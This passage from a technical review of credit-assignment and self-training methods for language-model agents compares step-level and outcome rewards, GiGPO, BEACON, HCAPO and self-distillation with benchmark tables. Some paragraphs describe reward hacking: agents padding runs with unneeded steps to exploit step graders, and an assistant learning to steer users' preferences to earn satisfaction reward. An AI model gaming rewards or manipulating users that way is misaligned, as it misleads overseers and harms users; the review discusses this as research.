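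In the large version of the experiment, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The step labels came mostly from convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome reward model was trained on a random sample about ten times as large.

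The small version removed this difference. The large step reward model stood in for the human labellers, and smaller reward models trained on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- Step labels marked each step as right or wrong, up to the first mistake.
- Whole-solution labels recorded only whether the large reward model accepted the entire solution.
- Answer labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct.

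Step labels worked best at every amount of data, from one to 200 solutions per problem, followed by whole-solution labels and then answer labels. The last two both mark each solution as a whole, but answer labels did worse because an answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Only the gap between step labels and whole-solution labels measures the value of knowing where the first mistake is.

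Lightman and colleagues consider whole-solution labels a fairer baseline than final-answer checks, since MATH may exaggerate how often correct answers are reached by faulty reasoning. For coding agents, final-answer checks may be the more relevant baseline, because faulty code can also pass tests.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The trend in the small experiment suggests that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. With equal numbers of labels, step labels give better results. Whether they also give better results for the same money depends on whether a person or an automatic check grades the solutions. A person who judges a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so the step label costs little extra. An automatic answer check costs almost nothing, so step labels are much more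 expensive by comparison.

A reward model that ranks finished solutions well may still be a poor guide for training, because the solver can learn to exploit it.

### Choosing among tool-use runs

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to tool use with *ToolComp*, a benchmark of 485 questions that require several dependent tool calls, such as a web search followed by a Python calculation. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on synthetic data in which GPT-4o judged and corrected each step. An 8-billion-parameter agent then made 50 attempts at each question, and the reward models repeatedly chose the best from a random sample of 30 of those attempts.

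The step reward model's choice was correct 42.65% of the time and the outcome reward model's 23.89%. After the agent had trained on good runs, the step reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead. These are large gaps, but they depend heavily on how one turns many step scores into a score for the run:

| Score of a run | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25 |
| Average step score | 25.74 |
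| Lowest step score | 23.68 |
| Product of step scores | 23.06 |

With any rule but the first, the step reward model would have scored more than 20 points below the outcome reward model. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the lowest score penalise a mistake even if the agent later recovers, and that the product favours short runs. Lightman and colleagues found the product best for mathematics, which makes sense if one wrong line usually ruins a proof, whereas an agent can often repair its mistakes.

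The highest score tends to come from a late step, so the winning rule may partly check whether the agent ended up in a good position. If so, some of its advantage comes from judging the outcome better rather than from crediting earlier steps more precisely. The choice of labels also mattered. Showing the reward model what each tool returned raised its accuracy from 55.43% to 60.25%, and grading the parts of a step separately lowered it to 49.48%. The researchers appear to have picked the best combination on the same questions used for the final comparison, which would slightly inflate the step reward model's result. As in the study of MATH problems, nobody trained an agent with the winning grades.

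### The case against learned step graders

Graders of this kind are expensive and fallible. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their human labels on school math problems because raters disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues hired only people who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of test questions. Judging a turn in a software repair is harder than judging a step in a math problem.

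Agents can also exploit the graders, which is one reason DeepSeek did not use such graders in large-scale training. Zhang describes how this can happen when a step's value is the sum of all later step scores. If a harmless directory listing earns 0.9, two unnecessary listings add 1.8 to the total without advancing the repair. A method called PURE therefore uses the lowest later score instead of the sum, so unnecessary steps don't increase the value. However, the lowest score ranked runs poorly in *ToolComp*, and an agent trained with it might learn to avoid any step that risks a low score, including a useful experiment.

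Models can also exploit rewards based on final outcomes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction, which could learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people grade each action on its own merits, the action gets no credit for later changes in users' preferences. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and grading steps elsewhere. Software repair doesn't fit neatly into either case, because test suites are usually reliable but seldom complete.

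Many researchers who train agents try to avoid choosing between final-outcome and step-level supervision by calculating credit for each step from final outcomes. Jia and colleagues proved that this can work in principle when the data cover good behaviour well.

### What ALFWorld and WebShop ask of an agent

Most of these methods have been evaluated on the same two tests. The first is ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. If the goal is to heat an object and put it somewhere, the agent must find the object, pick it up, heat it and carry it there, typing one command per turn. The 4,639 tasks are of six types, one of which requires moving two objects. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a run can take up to 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens.

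WebShop is a simulated shopping site with more than 1.1 million products. The agent receives a description of what a customer wants, then searches, browses product pages and buys an item. *GAGPO* (2026), which uses both environments, allows 15 turns per purchase.

These tasks are much smaller than software repair tasks. They suit research on credit assignment because runs take little compute, success is easy to check, and a program can detect when two runs have reached the same page or the same place in the house.

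### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, relies on such repeated states. Eight runs at one shopping task will often show the agent the same page of search results. GiGPO collects every action taken from that page and compares what followed. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$\hat A_t=A^{\text{run}}+\omega\,\big(G_t-\bar G(s_t)\big),\qquad G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

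R is the final reward, T is the last turn, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the reward for turns further from the end. Ḡ is the average of G over all visits to the same state, and ω sets the weight of the step term. This version does not divide by a standard deviation.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with two runs. To put numbers on it, suppose that in one run the agent opens the wrong item at turn 2, goes back, opens the right item at turn 4 and buys it at turn 5. In the other it moves to the next page of results and fails. With γ at 0.95 and ω at 1, the three choices made on the results page get these weights:

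| Choice | G | Step term | Total with GRPO's ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

The ranking is correct, but the wrong item scores only slightly below the right one and is still reinforced. It scores lower only because success came two turns later, since GiGPO cannot detect that the item was wrong. More runs improve the estimate, because agents that open the wrong item will sometimes run out of turns.

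GiGPO's extra arithmetic added about half a second to each six-minute training iteration and required no additional runs. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the state groups contained only one action, so most had multiple actions to compare. If no state repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. That could easily happen in software engineering, where changing one character in a file creates a new state.

States can also look the same when the agent has different work left to do. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives an ALFWorld example in which the agent visits a countertop twice with empty hands, but has already found and moved a target object before one of the visits. The short description of the state is identical both times, so comparing the two actions confuses the quality of the action with earlier progress.

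### Splitting runs at milestones

BEACON, from Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, cuts each run into segments at milestones such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. A program detects them from changes in the environment. Every step in a completed segment earns a reward that is larger the closer the step is to the milestone:

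$$r_t=\gamma^{\,t_k-t}$$

where t_k is the turn at which the agent reached milestone k, and the milestone itself is worth 1. BEACON subtracts the average reward per step among the runs that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

Suppose an agent finds and picks up a potato in four turns in one run and ten in another. With γ at 0.95, the average reward per step is 0.93 in the quick run and 0.80 in the slow one, and the mean of these two averages is 0.865. Relative to that mean, the final step gets +0.135 in both runs, while the first step gets −0.01 in the quick run and −0.23 in the slow one, which discourages wandering. Nothing that happens after the agent picks up the potato affects these numbers.

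This helps most when all eight runs fail, because GRPO and GiGPO then have no learning signal, while BEACON can still reward the runs that got halfway. Such partial successes made up 39–47% of runs during GRPO training on ALFWorld. BEACON's advantage therefore comes partly from additional information. A milestone detector grades steps exactly and with little compute, but somebody has to write one for each environment. This is easy for household chores, but it is much less clear which events should count as milestones when an agent is looking for the cause of a crash.

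Wang and colleagues also object that GRPO gives contradictory signals. At the peak, over 40% of the actions that agents repeated in identical states got a positive weight in one run and a negative weight in another. These contradictions are noise rather than errors, because the weights average out correctly over enough runs, but eight runs are seldom enough.

The tests in which Wang and colleagues removed or damaged parts of BEACON are the most informative part of the paper. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, they found:

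| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4 |
| Half of the milestones removed | 82.8 |
| Reward only for the milestone step itself | 81.2 |
| Cuts at random points instead of milestones | 74.2 |
| GRPO | 72.8 |
| Same reward for every step in a completed segment | 71.8 |
| No credit for the final outcome | 23.4 |

Knowing the true milestones accounts for most of the gain, since random cuts barely beat GRPO. In the last row, an agent trained only on program-verified milestones still failed three-quarters of its tasks, which supports outcome supervision more strongly than any argument about labelling costs. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent learned actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, where milestones lie closer to the goal, the same version reached 67.9%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

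Adding step credit to the final reward reduces this danger but does not remove it. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds step scores from a separate decision model to GRPO and similar methods, and acknowledges that these scores can change which behaviour training produces.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Once a run has succeeded, one can ask how much each action contributed. Hindsight credit assignment answers with a ratio:

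$$\rho_t=\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(\text{success}\mid s_t)}$$

The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. If picking up the potato raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%, the ratio is 2, and the action should get twice the usual credit. An action that doesn't change the chance of success has a ratio of 1.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio with the agent's own model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and calculates the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. This resembles self-distillation with privileged information, except that HCAPO uses the probabilities to weight each action rather than as a target to imitate.

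HCAPO approximates the ratio by dividing an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the run, instead of by the probability of the same action without the hint. An agent might open the only door in a room with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it knows the outcome, so the true ratio is 1. If the run's average is 0.6, HCAPO gives the action a ratio of 1.5 merely because it was predictable. An unusual but decisive action could also lose credit, although HCAPO limits this harm by ignoring negative hindsight signals in successful runs.

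The method also does little for failed runs. It multiplies the ratio by the final reward, so every step of a failed run gets zero and its good turns score the same as its bad ones. *GraphHCA* (2026) instead uses the right-hand side of the equation and estimates a chance of success for each state. This avoids the second pass through the model that made HCAPO the slowest at assigning credit among the methods *GraphHCA* timed.

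### How far to trust the gains

All three methods report clear improvements over GRPO. These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, without dividing | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| BEACON | 94.5 | 79.7 |

An optional step that spreads HCAPO's credit over neighbouring actions raises its ALFWorld result to 96.9%. Without it, HCAPO is about level with GiGPO.

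Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. Forty compare their method with one that grades whole runs, and 39 remove the new component to see what it contributes. Only 19 fully match the model, data and computing budget. Ten repeat the training, and seven repeat only the evaluation. Twenty-one give no measure of uncertainty, so readers cannot tell whether the reported gains are due to chance. The papers are not a random sample, and a missing detail does not prove that a method fails.

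The GiGPO comparison meets these standards fairly well. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every method and trained each one three times. If the spreads they report are standard deviations, GiGPO's lead on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (86.7% against 72.8%) is about six standard errors, which is convincing. On WebShop with the larger model, the version that divides by the standard deviation leads by 6.7 points, but this is only about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence from three runs.

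The leads of the later methods are harder to judge. The GRPO results in the papers on BEACON and HCAPO match those of Feng and colleagues to the decimal. Both teams almost certainly copied the numbers, since separate training runs would hardly agree so closely. The reported gains would then include the effects of any differences in software or settings. For WebShop, Wang and colleagues also compared BEACON with the weaker version of GiGPO. Against the stronger version, BEACON's lead with the 7-billion-parameter model is 4.5 points instead of 6.9.

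The copied numbers also weaken BEACON's most interesting result. With the smaller model, its lead over GRPO grows from 20 points on short ALFWorld tasks to 39 on long ones, as one would expect if step credit matters more over many turns. However, the long-task figures for GRPO and GiGPO are identical to those Feng and colleagues report for two-object tasks. The "long" group therefore seems to contain only one type of task, and something other than the number of turns that makes handling two objects difficult could explain the gap.

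Other papers show that researchers can set up nominally identical tests differently. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists earlier results in separate blocks because some come from an older version of the training software and some allow 30 turns on WebShop instead of 15. Its own method reaches 98.18% on ALFWorld, which leaves little room to distinguish better methods. The spread it reports there comes from testing one selected version of the model three times, so it does not show whether a second training run would do as well.

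*GAGPO* makes a more careful comparison by rerunning the baselines with the same software and settings as the new method. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* goes further on ALFWorld. It trains GRPO, GiGPO and its own addition to GRPO three times each on the same three sequences of games, so no method gets a luckier order of tasks than another.

How best to divide a fixed amount of computation remains the least settled issue. A developer can collect more runs and give each a single grade, or collect fewer and use the remaining computation to work out which steps mattered. Zhang found no paper that compares these options systematically, and conjectures that finer credit becomes worthwhile as runs get longer. GiGPO largely avoids this trade-off because it adds negligible computation. Hindsight scoring needs another pass through the model for every run, and restarting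 a task from the middle needs many more runs, so both would have to outperform GRPO given the same computation for additional attempts.

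## Experiments that repeat filtered self-training over several rounds

Four experiments published between 2023 and 2026 trained language-model agents on selections of their own runs. None went beyond three rounds. In the three experiments with more than one round, each later round helped the agent less than the first.

### A search agent with a grade for every step

Aksitov and colleagues built an agent that answers questions by searching the web. It decides whether it needs more information and, if so, writes a query and summarises the results. It can repeat this up to ten times before drafting an answer. It then checks that the draft addresses the question, and afterwards that the search results support it. Each step is a separate call to PaLM 2, a Google language model.

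The largest version of PaLM 2 generated training data by attempting 2,000 questions. At each step, it wrote four candidates and continued from the most probable one. An instruction-tuned copy of the model then ranked the candidates, and the top-ranked one became the training target for that step.

Aksitov and colleagues call their approach process-based, and it barely qualifies as outcome supervision. They did not check the final answers of the training runs, even where the question sets included correct answers, and runs that ended in a wrong answer stayed in the data. Correct answers mattered only indirectly, through scores on Bamboogle, a test of 125 questions that each require two facts, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training and whether to start another round.

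The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Bamboogle, averaged over ten attempts and judged by PaLM 2.

| Training data | Smallest model | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | – | – | 70.3 |
| 500 runs, filtered by hand | 44.7 | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| First round, 2,000 runs | 54.4 | 61.9 | 74.0 |
| Second round, 8,000 runs | 65.9 | 69.7 | 76.1 |

Only the large model trained on its own runs, and it gained 3.7 points in the first round and 2.1 in the second. The smaller models learned from the large one, so their gains come from ordinary distillation. The researchers also wrote 100 new questions and saved them for the final test. Human graders marked 68% of the large model's answers correct before training and 74% after the second round, a difference of six questions that could easily be due to chance.

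### Two rounds of software repair

Pan and colleagues filtered runs by whether they passed a test suite, which is outcome supervision. They used MoatlessTools, a scaffold that takes the agent through fixed stages of a repair. This shortens the runs and makes early success more likely. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 19.0% of problems with MoatlessTools and 3.0% with OpenHands, a scaffold that leaves the planning to the model.

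In each round, the agent made 30 attempts at each of 230 relatively easy tasks. The researchers kept at most two passing runs per task, preferring those with the fewest turns, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested it on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The table also gives the share of attempts that left the code unchanged.

| | 7B model: solved (%) | 7B model: no edit (%) | 32B model: solved (%) | 32B model: no edit (%) |
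|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0 | 56.3 | 19.0 | 24.3 |
| After round 1 | 9.0 | 29.0 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| After round 2 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 9.7 |

The smaller model solved 30 problems, up from 21, and the larger one solved 59, up from 57. Pan and colleagues found negligible improvement after that. Both models learned to submit an edit much more often, but the larger model's extra edits in the second round solved no additional problems.

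The researchers attribute the larger model's limited gains to the scaffold's restricted choice of actions and to filtered fine-tuning itself, but they tested neither explanation. They also updated all the weights of the smaller model but trained the larger one with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, so the experiment cannot show that larger models benefit less.

After two rounds of training, though, the larger model could still solve some problems that it did not solve reliably in a single attempt. When a separately trained verifier chose the most promising of eight attempts, the share of solved problems rose from 19.7% to 26.3%.

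In OpenHands, self-training made the agent worse. Pan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 passing runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 15.3% of the problems. This model then produced 868 passing runs of its own. A fresh copy trained on both sets solved only 8.7%. The researchers suggest trying a stronger starting model or a more advanced method such as proximal policy optimisation. Perhaps the agent's own runs, which outnumbered the others, covered too many easy tasks or contained poorer habits, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

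### Medical coding and the change of method

In *MedAgentGym*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to write and run code for biomedical tasks, such as finding information in patient records. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 of its own successful runs. They then trained it in two stages of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. For these stages, the agent made eight new attempts per task. The researchers paired the correct attempt that a verifier scored highest with the incorrect one it scored lowest, which gave 4,298 pairs.

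Each stage improved the agent, but by less than the one before. Xu and colleagues explain that the remaining tasks were harder and left the model less to explore. However, the method changed after the first stage, so the shrinking gains do not isolate the effect of repetition. The gains also shrank when the agent instead learned from runs by GPT-4.1 mini. Fine-tuning raised its average score from 16.9 to 53.9, and adding DPO raised it to 59.9. The first stage may help so much because it teaches the agent how to operate in its environment, which it needs to learn only once.

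### What the filter contributes

*daVinci-Agency* reports that GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across five benchmarks before self-training. One round of training on its own runs lowered the average to 0.205 without filtering but raised it to 0.421 with filtering, so filtering mainly prevented damage. The small gain over the original model came entirely from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where the score rose from 0.062 to 0.169. The average over the other four benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.48.

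The filter was another call to GLM-4.6, not a test suite. This judge compared the agent's code with the change that human programmers had made and accepted scores of at least 0.8 out of 1. The agent could revise rejected work up to three times using the judge's comments. Because the judge had access to the correct solution, its comments could reveal parts of that solution to the agent.

The choice of tasks mattered too. In the paper's main experiment, which also scored the agent on airline tasks, training GLM-4.6 on 239 of its own runs at chains of related software changes raised its average score from 0.441 to 0.475. Training it on 2,786 of its own runs at isolated changes lowered the average to 0.315, so a larger set of self-generated data can produce a much worse agent than a smaller set.

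### Why the gains level off

One likely cause is that easy tasks dominate the training data. Pan and colleagues tested their limit on runs per task with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Most runs kept per task | Training runs | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7 |
| No limit | 172 | 9.3 |

Most of the passing runs came from a few easy tasks. Only 36 tasks had any passing runs, and the 20 tasks with three or more, about 9% of all tasks, supplied 150 of the 172. There is little evidence that limiting the number of runs per task improves the agent. With the best limit, which kept 62 runs, the agent solved only one more test problem than with no limit, and a limit of three gave a worse result than either. Still, training on 62 runs can be about as useful as training on all 172, and it takes less time.

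The same counts show a bigger obstacle, which is that the other 194 tasks contributed nothing even after 30 attempts each. The cleanest test of this problem is in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, where models that never produced the rewarded quotation learned nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that tasks without a correct attempt are the ones that most need new reasoning, and proposes using a curriculum to solve them. Xi and colleagues had some success with one kind of curriculum, which starts the model partway through a correct solution, but they tested it on reasoning problems, not on agents.

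Training could also reduce the variety of an agent's behaviour, so new attempts would add little information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured this for an agent that searches a small collection of documents. In 64 attempts at a question, the untrained agent used an average of 40.1 different sequences of search queries. An agent trained to imitate expert runs used 14.7, and one trained with GRPO used 45.5. The expert runs came from human annotations of the relevant documents. Filtered self-training may reduce variety less, because it imitates behaviour the model already has. None of the four self-training experiments counted strategies after each round.

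Zhai and colleagues also tried to remedy this by giving a small bonus to runs that found a set of documents not yet seen in the current training batch. On the questions that required dependent searches, the agent trained with the bonus solved four that the untrained agent had never solved, but lost three that the untrained agent had solved. GRPO without the bonus gained five and lost one, so the bonus didn't help.

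Finally, runs can become outdated as the model improves. Aksitov and colleagues came closest to testing this on an agent when they trained their smallest model on equal numbers of runs from each round. It scored 54.4% with 2,000 first-round runs and 63.4% with 2,000 second-round runs. Using all 8,000 second-round runs added only 2.5 points. Switching to second-round runs therefore helped far more than adding more of them, but those runs also came from a better teacher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age. *DeepSeekMath* tested this better in mathematics, where training on fresh solutions outperformed training on solutions from the starting model.

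However, new runs do not always improve the agent. The 32-billion-parameter repair agent collected new runs for its second round but solved no more problems than after the first. Filtered self-training also did not improve as a baseline in ReSAIL, a study of agents that act as their own step-level teachers.

### New ability or better odds

The plateau raises the question of whether training on outcomes can teach a model anything new, or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers try to answer this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts at a task passed, the usual estimate is

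$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model passes a task in two of 64 attempts, its estimated pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is 24%. Suppose training raises the success rate on a task from 5% to 50%. Pass@1 rises by 45 points, but pass@64 rises by less than four, because the original model already had a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training added new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get many attempts.

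*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards usually does not extend a model's reasoning capacity. The training produced no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and the trained models remained bounded by what their starting models could do. Training often raised pass@1 without raising pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered pass@k at large k. The paper suggests that the cause may be poor exploration or the lack of interaction with an environment over several turns. If the lack of interaction is the cause, agents might behave differently.

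*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each, and it succeeded on 23.5% of single random attempts. These problems were easy, however, and the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning and improved formatting much more.

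Researchers disagree about whether prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that it can. They also cite work that attributes such gains to new combinations of existing skills. Whether a new combination counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but such combinations matter for agents because their tasks often consist entirely of combining familiar steps.

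### Tests on agents

Zhai and colleagues compared an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent with a copy trained by GRPO on 200 questions. The hardest test questions required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first identify the director. With 64 attempts, the untrained agent solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained one solved 81. On questions with two independent searches, the untrained agent solved 82 and the trained one 86.

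The researchers conclude that training expanded the agent's abilities, but the evidence is weak. On the dependent searches, the trained agent solved five questions that the untrained agent did not, and failed one that the untrained agent solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. Including the independent searches brings the totals to ten gains and two losses, which is stronger evidence. But the untrained agent may still be able to solve a question it failed 64 times, because an agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

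The trained agent was also slightly worse on a single attempt at the dependent searches, succeeding 33.5% of the time compared with 36.3% for the untrained agent. It overtook the untrained agent only when given about four attempts. This is odd because the training rewards success on each attempt. A more random agent could produce the same pattern, since variety lowers accuracy on one attempt but helps over many. Running the untrained agent at higher temperatures would test this explanation, and Zhai and colleagues list such tests as future work.

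Zhu and colleagues found larger gains across four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake in a grid world, writing code over several turns, calling functions, and querying databases. The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The researchers then varied the turn limit for each attempt. The table gives pass@8 in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Untrained, quarter of turns | GRPO, quarter of turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
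|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Coding | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Function calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Databases | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

The pattern was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training helped on every task when the model had all the turns, but on none when it had only a quarter of them. Varying the turn limit during training largely fixed this. On the frozen lake task, for example, it raised GRPO's score with a quarter of the turns from 28.7% to 37.6% without lowering the score with all turns.

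To find out why the extra turns mattered, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained agents in identical situations and graded their next actions. Much of what the trained agent had learned was how to recover from mistakes. It chose better actions in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of frozen-lake situations, but these shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers first inserted a mistake. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained agent completed 38.5% of coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained agent.

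Most of the trained agent's individual actions were also fairly plausible under the untrained model, but the complete successful runs were much less probable under it than under the trained model. This partly reconciles the two sides. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row. An agent that makes each choice correctly half of the time has about a one in 16,000 chance of completing the task at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the probability of each correct choice to 80%, that chance becomes 52%. In practice, the trained agent can then complete a task that the original could not, even though the original could already make each of the correct choices.

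The evidence from agents is mixed, since *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* found that untrained models often solved more agent tasks than trained ones when given enough attempts. Zhu and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their results may not apply to repeated filtered self-training. A filter that selects for short runs, like the one in the software-repair experiment, could discard many runs in which an agent recovers from a mistake.

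## Experiments in which the agent is its own step-level teacher

In self-distillation with privileged information, a copy of the agent is also given a solution, an error message or a summary of the run. The copy scores every token, and training moves the agent towards the copy's predictions. This credits individual steps without the repeated states, milestones or extra runs that most other methods of doing so need. Unlike filtered self-training, it can also learn from failed runs.

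### How the self-teacher scores a token

When the agent repairing the empty-column bug turned to the wrong file, it gave that choice a probability of 0.6, and a copy that had seen the error message gave it 0.1. The full update also involves the files that the agent did not choose. Treat each file name as a single token:

| File | Agent's probability | Copy's probability | Push on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
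| Wrong file | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 down |
| Right file | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 up |
| Any other file | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

A common measure of the distance between the two is the forward KL divergence,

$$D_n=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

where v runs over all possible next tokens, π_T is the copy and π_θ the agent. Here it comes to 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0, or 0.61. The loss for the run is the average of D_n over all the tokens that the agent wrote. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of these methods in mathematics, derive the update that follows. The logit of each possible token (its score before conversion to a probability) moves in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which gives the last column of the table.

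Opening the right file becomes more likely even if the agent never opened it, whereas GRPO can only change the probability of actions the agent took. When all eight runs fail, GRPO has no signal, but an error message can still change the copy's predictions. Scoring takes fairly little compute because the run already exists and the copy can process all its tokens in parallel.

This is meant to provide step-level signals without step labels. However, the gap between the two sets of probabilities measures how much the information changes the model's predictions, which may not match how much the step contributed to the result. For example, a copy that misreads the error message will push the agent towards the wrong file just as strongly.

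Some methods use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions and comes to 0.78 in the example. The choice matters when the agent cannot match the copy exactly. If the copy assigns equal probability to two repairs, the forward version heavily penalises an agent that gives either one almost no probability, while the reverse version lets the agent favour just one.

### OPSD, SDPO and OEL

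Two of the best-known methods appeared within days of each other in January 2026. Zhao and colleagues proposed on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), and Hübotter and colleagues proposed self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). "On-policy" means that the student generated the text being scored.

| | OPSD | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | A reference solution | Feedback from the environment, or a successful attempt at the same task |
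| Copy's weights | Frozen at the starting model | Follow the student slowly |
| Divergence | Forward, over all tokens, with each term capped | Reverse, over the student's most probable tokens |

OPSD needs a collection of solved problems, while SDPO suits coding and tool use, where the environment returns feedback on what went wrong. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the model, it gives a stable target but falls behind as the student improves. A teacher that is updated along with the student can improve too, but it can also pick up the student's mistakes.

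OPSD caps each term of the sum at 0.05 so that no single token dominates the loss. The cap suppresses large disagreements over style, but it can also suppress the most useful corrections. In the file example, the term for the right file is 0.78, which is above the cap. A capped term is constant and has no gradient, so under this formula the pull towards the right file disappears.

Both methods at first seemed to outperform GRPO or match it with much less generated text. OPSD sampled one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Robert and Qader point out that this does not make each update faster, since another study measured 20.6 seconds for an OPSD step and 11.2 seconds for a GRPO step on an 8-billion-parameter model. SDPO scored 48.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

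*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) turned the idea into a repeated loop called OEL. The agent works on tasks, a model extracts lessons from the runs, and training moves the agent towards what it would do with those lessons in its context. The improved agent then collects the next runs. No one has to supply solutions, because the extra information comes from the agent's own experience.

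### Three rounds of self-distillation

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeating this loop. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and TextCraft, a text game in which the agent combines ingredients into a target item. In each of three rounds, the agent made one attempt at each of 960 ALFWorld tasks or 240 TextCraft tasks. It then summarized every run, giving a short plan and the critical actions after a success, or a diagnosis and a corrected plan after a failure. Finally, it trained on these runs for 30 updates, without acting further in the environment.

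The 8-billion-parameter model began with a success rate of 57.0% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. These are its success rates after each round, in per cent:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-training | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

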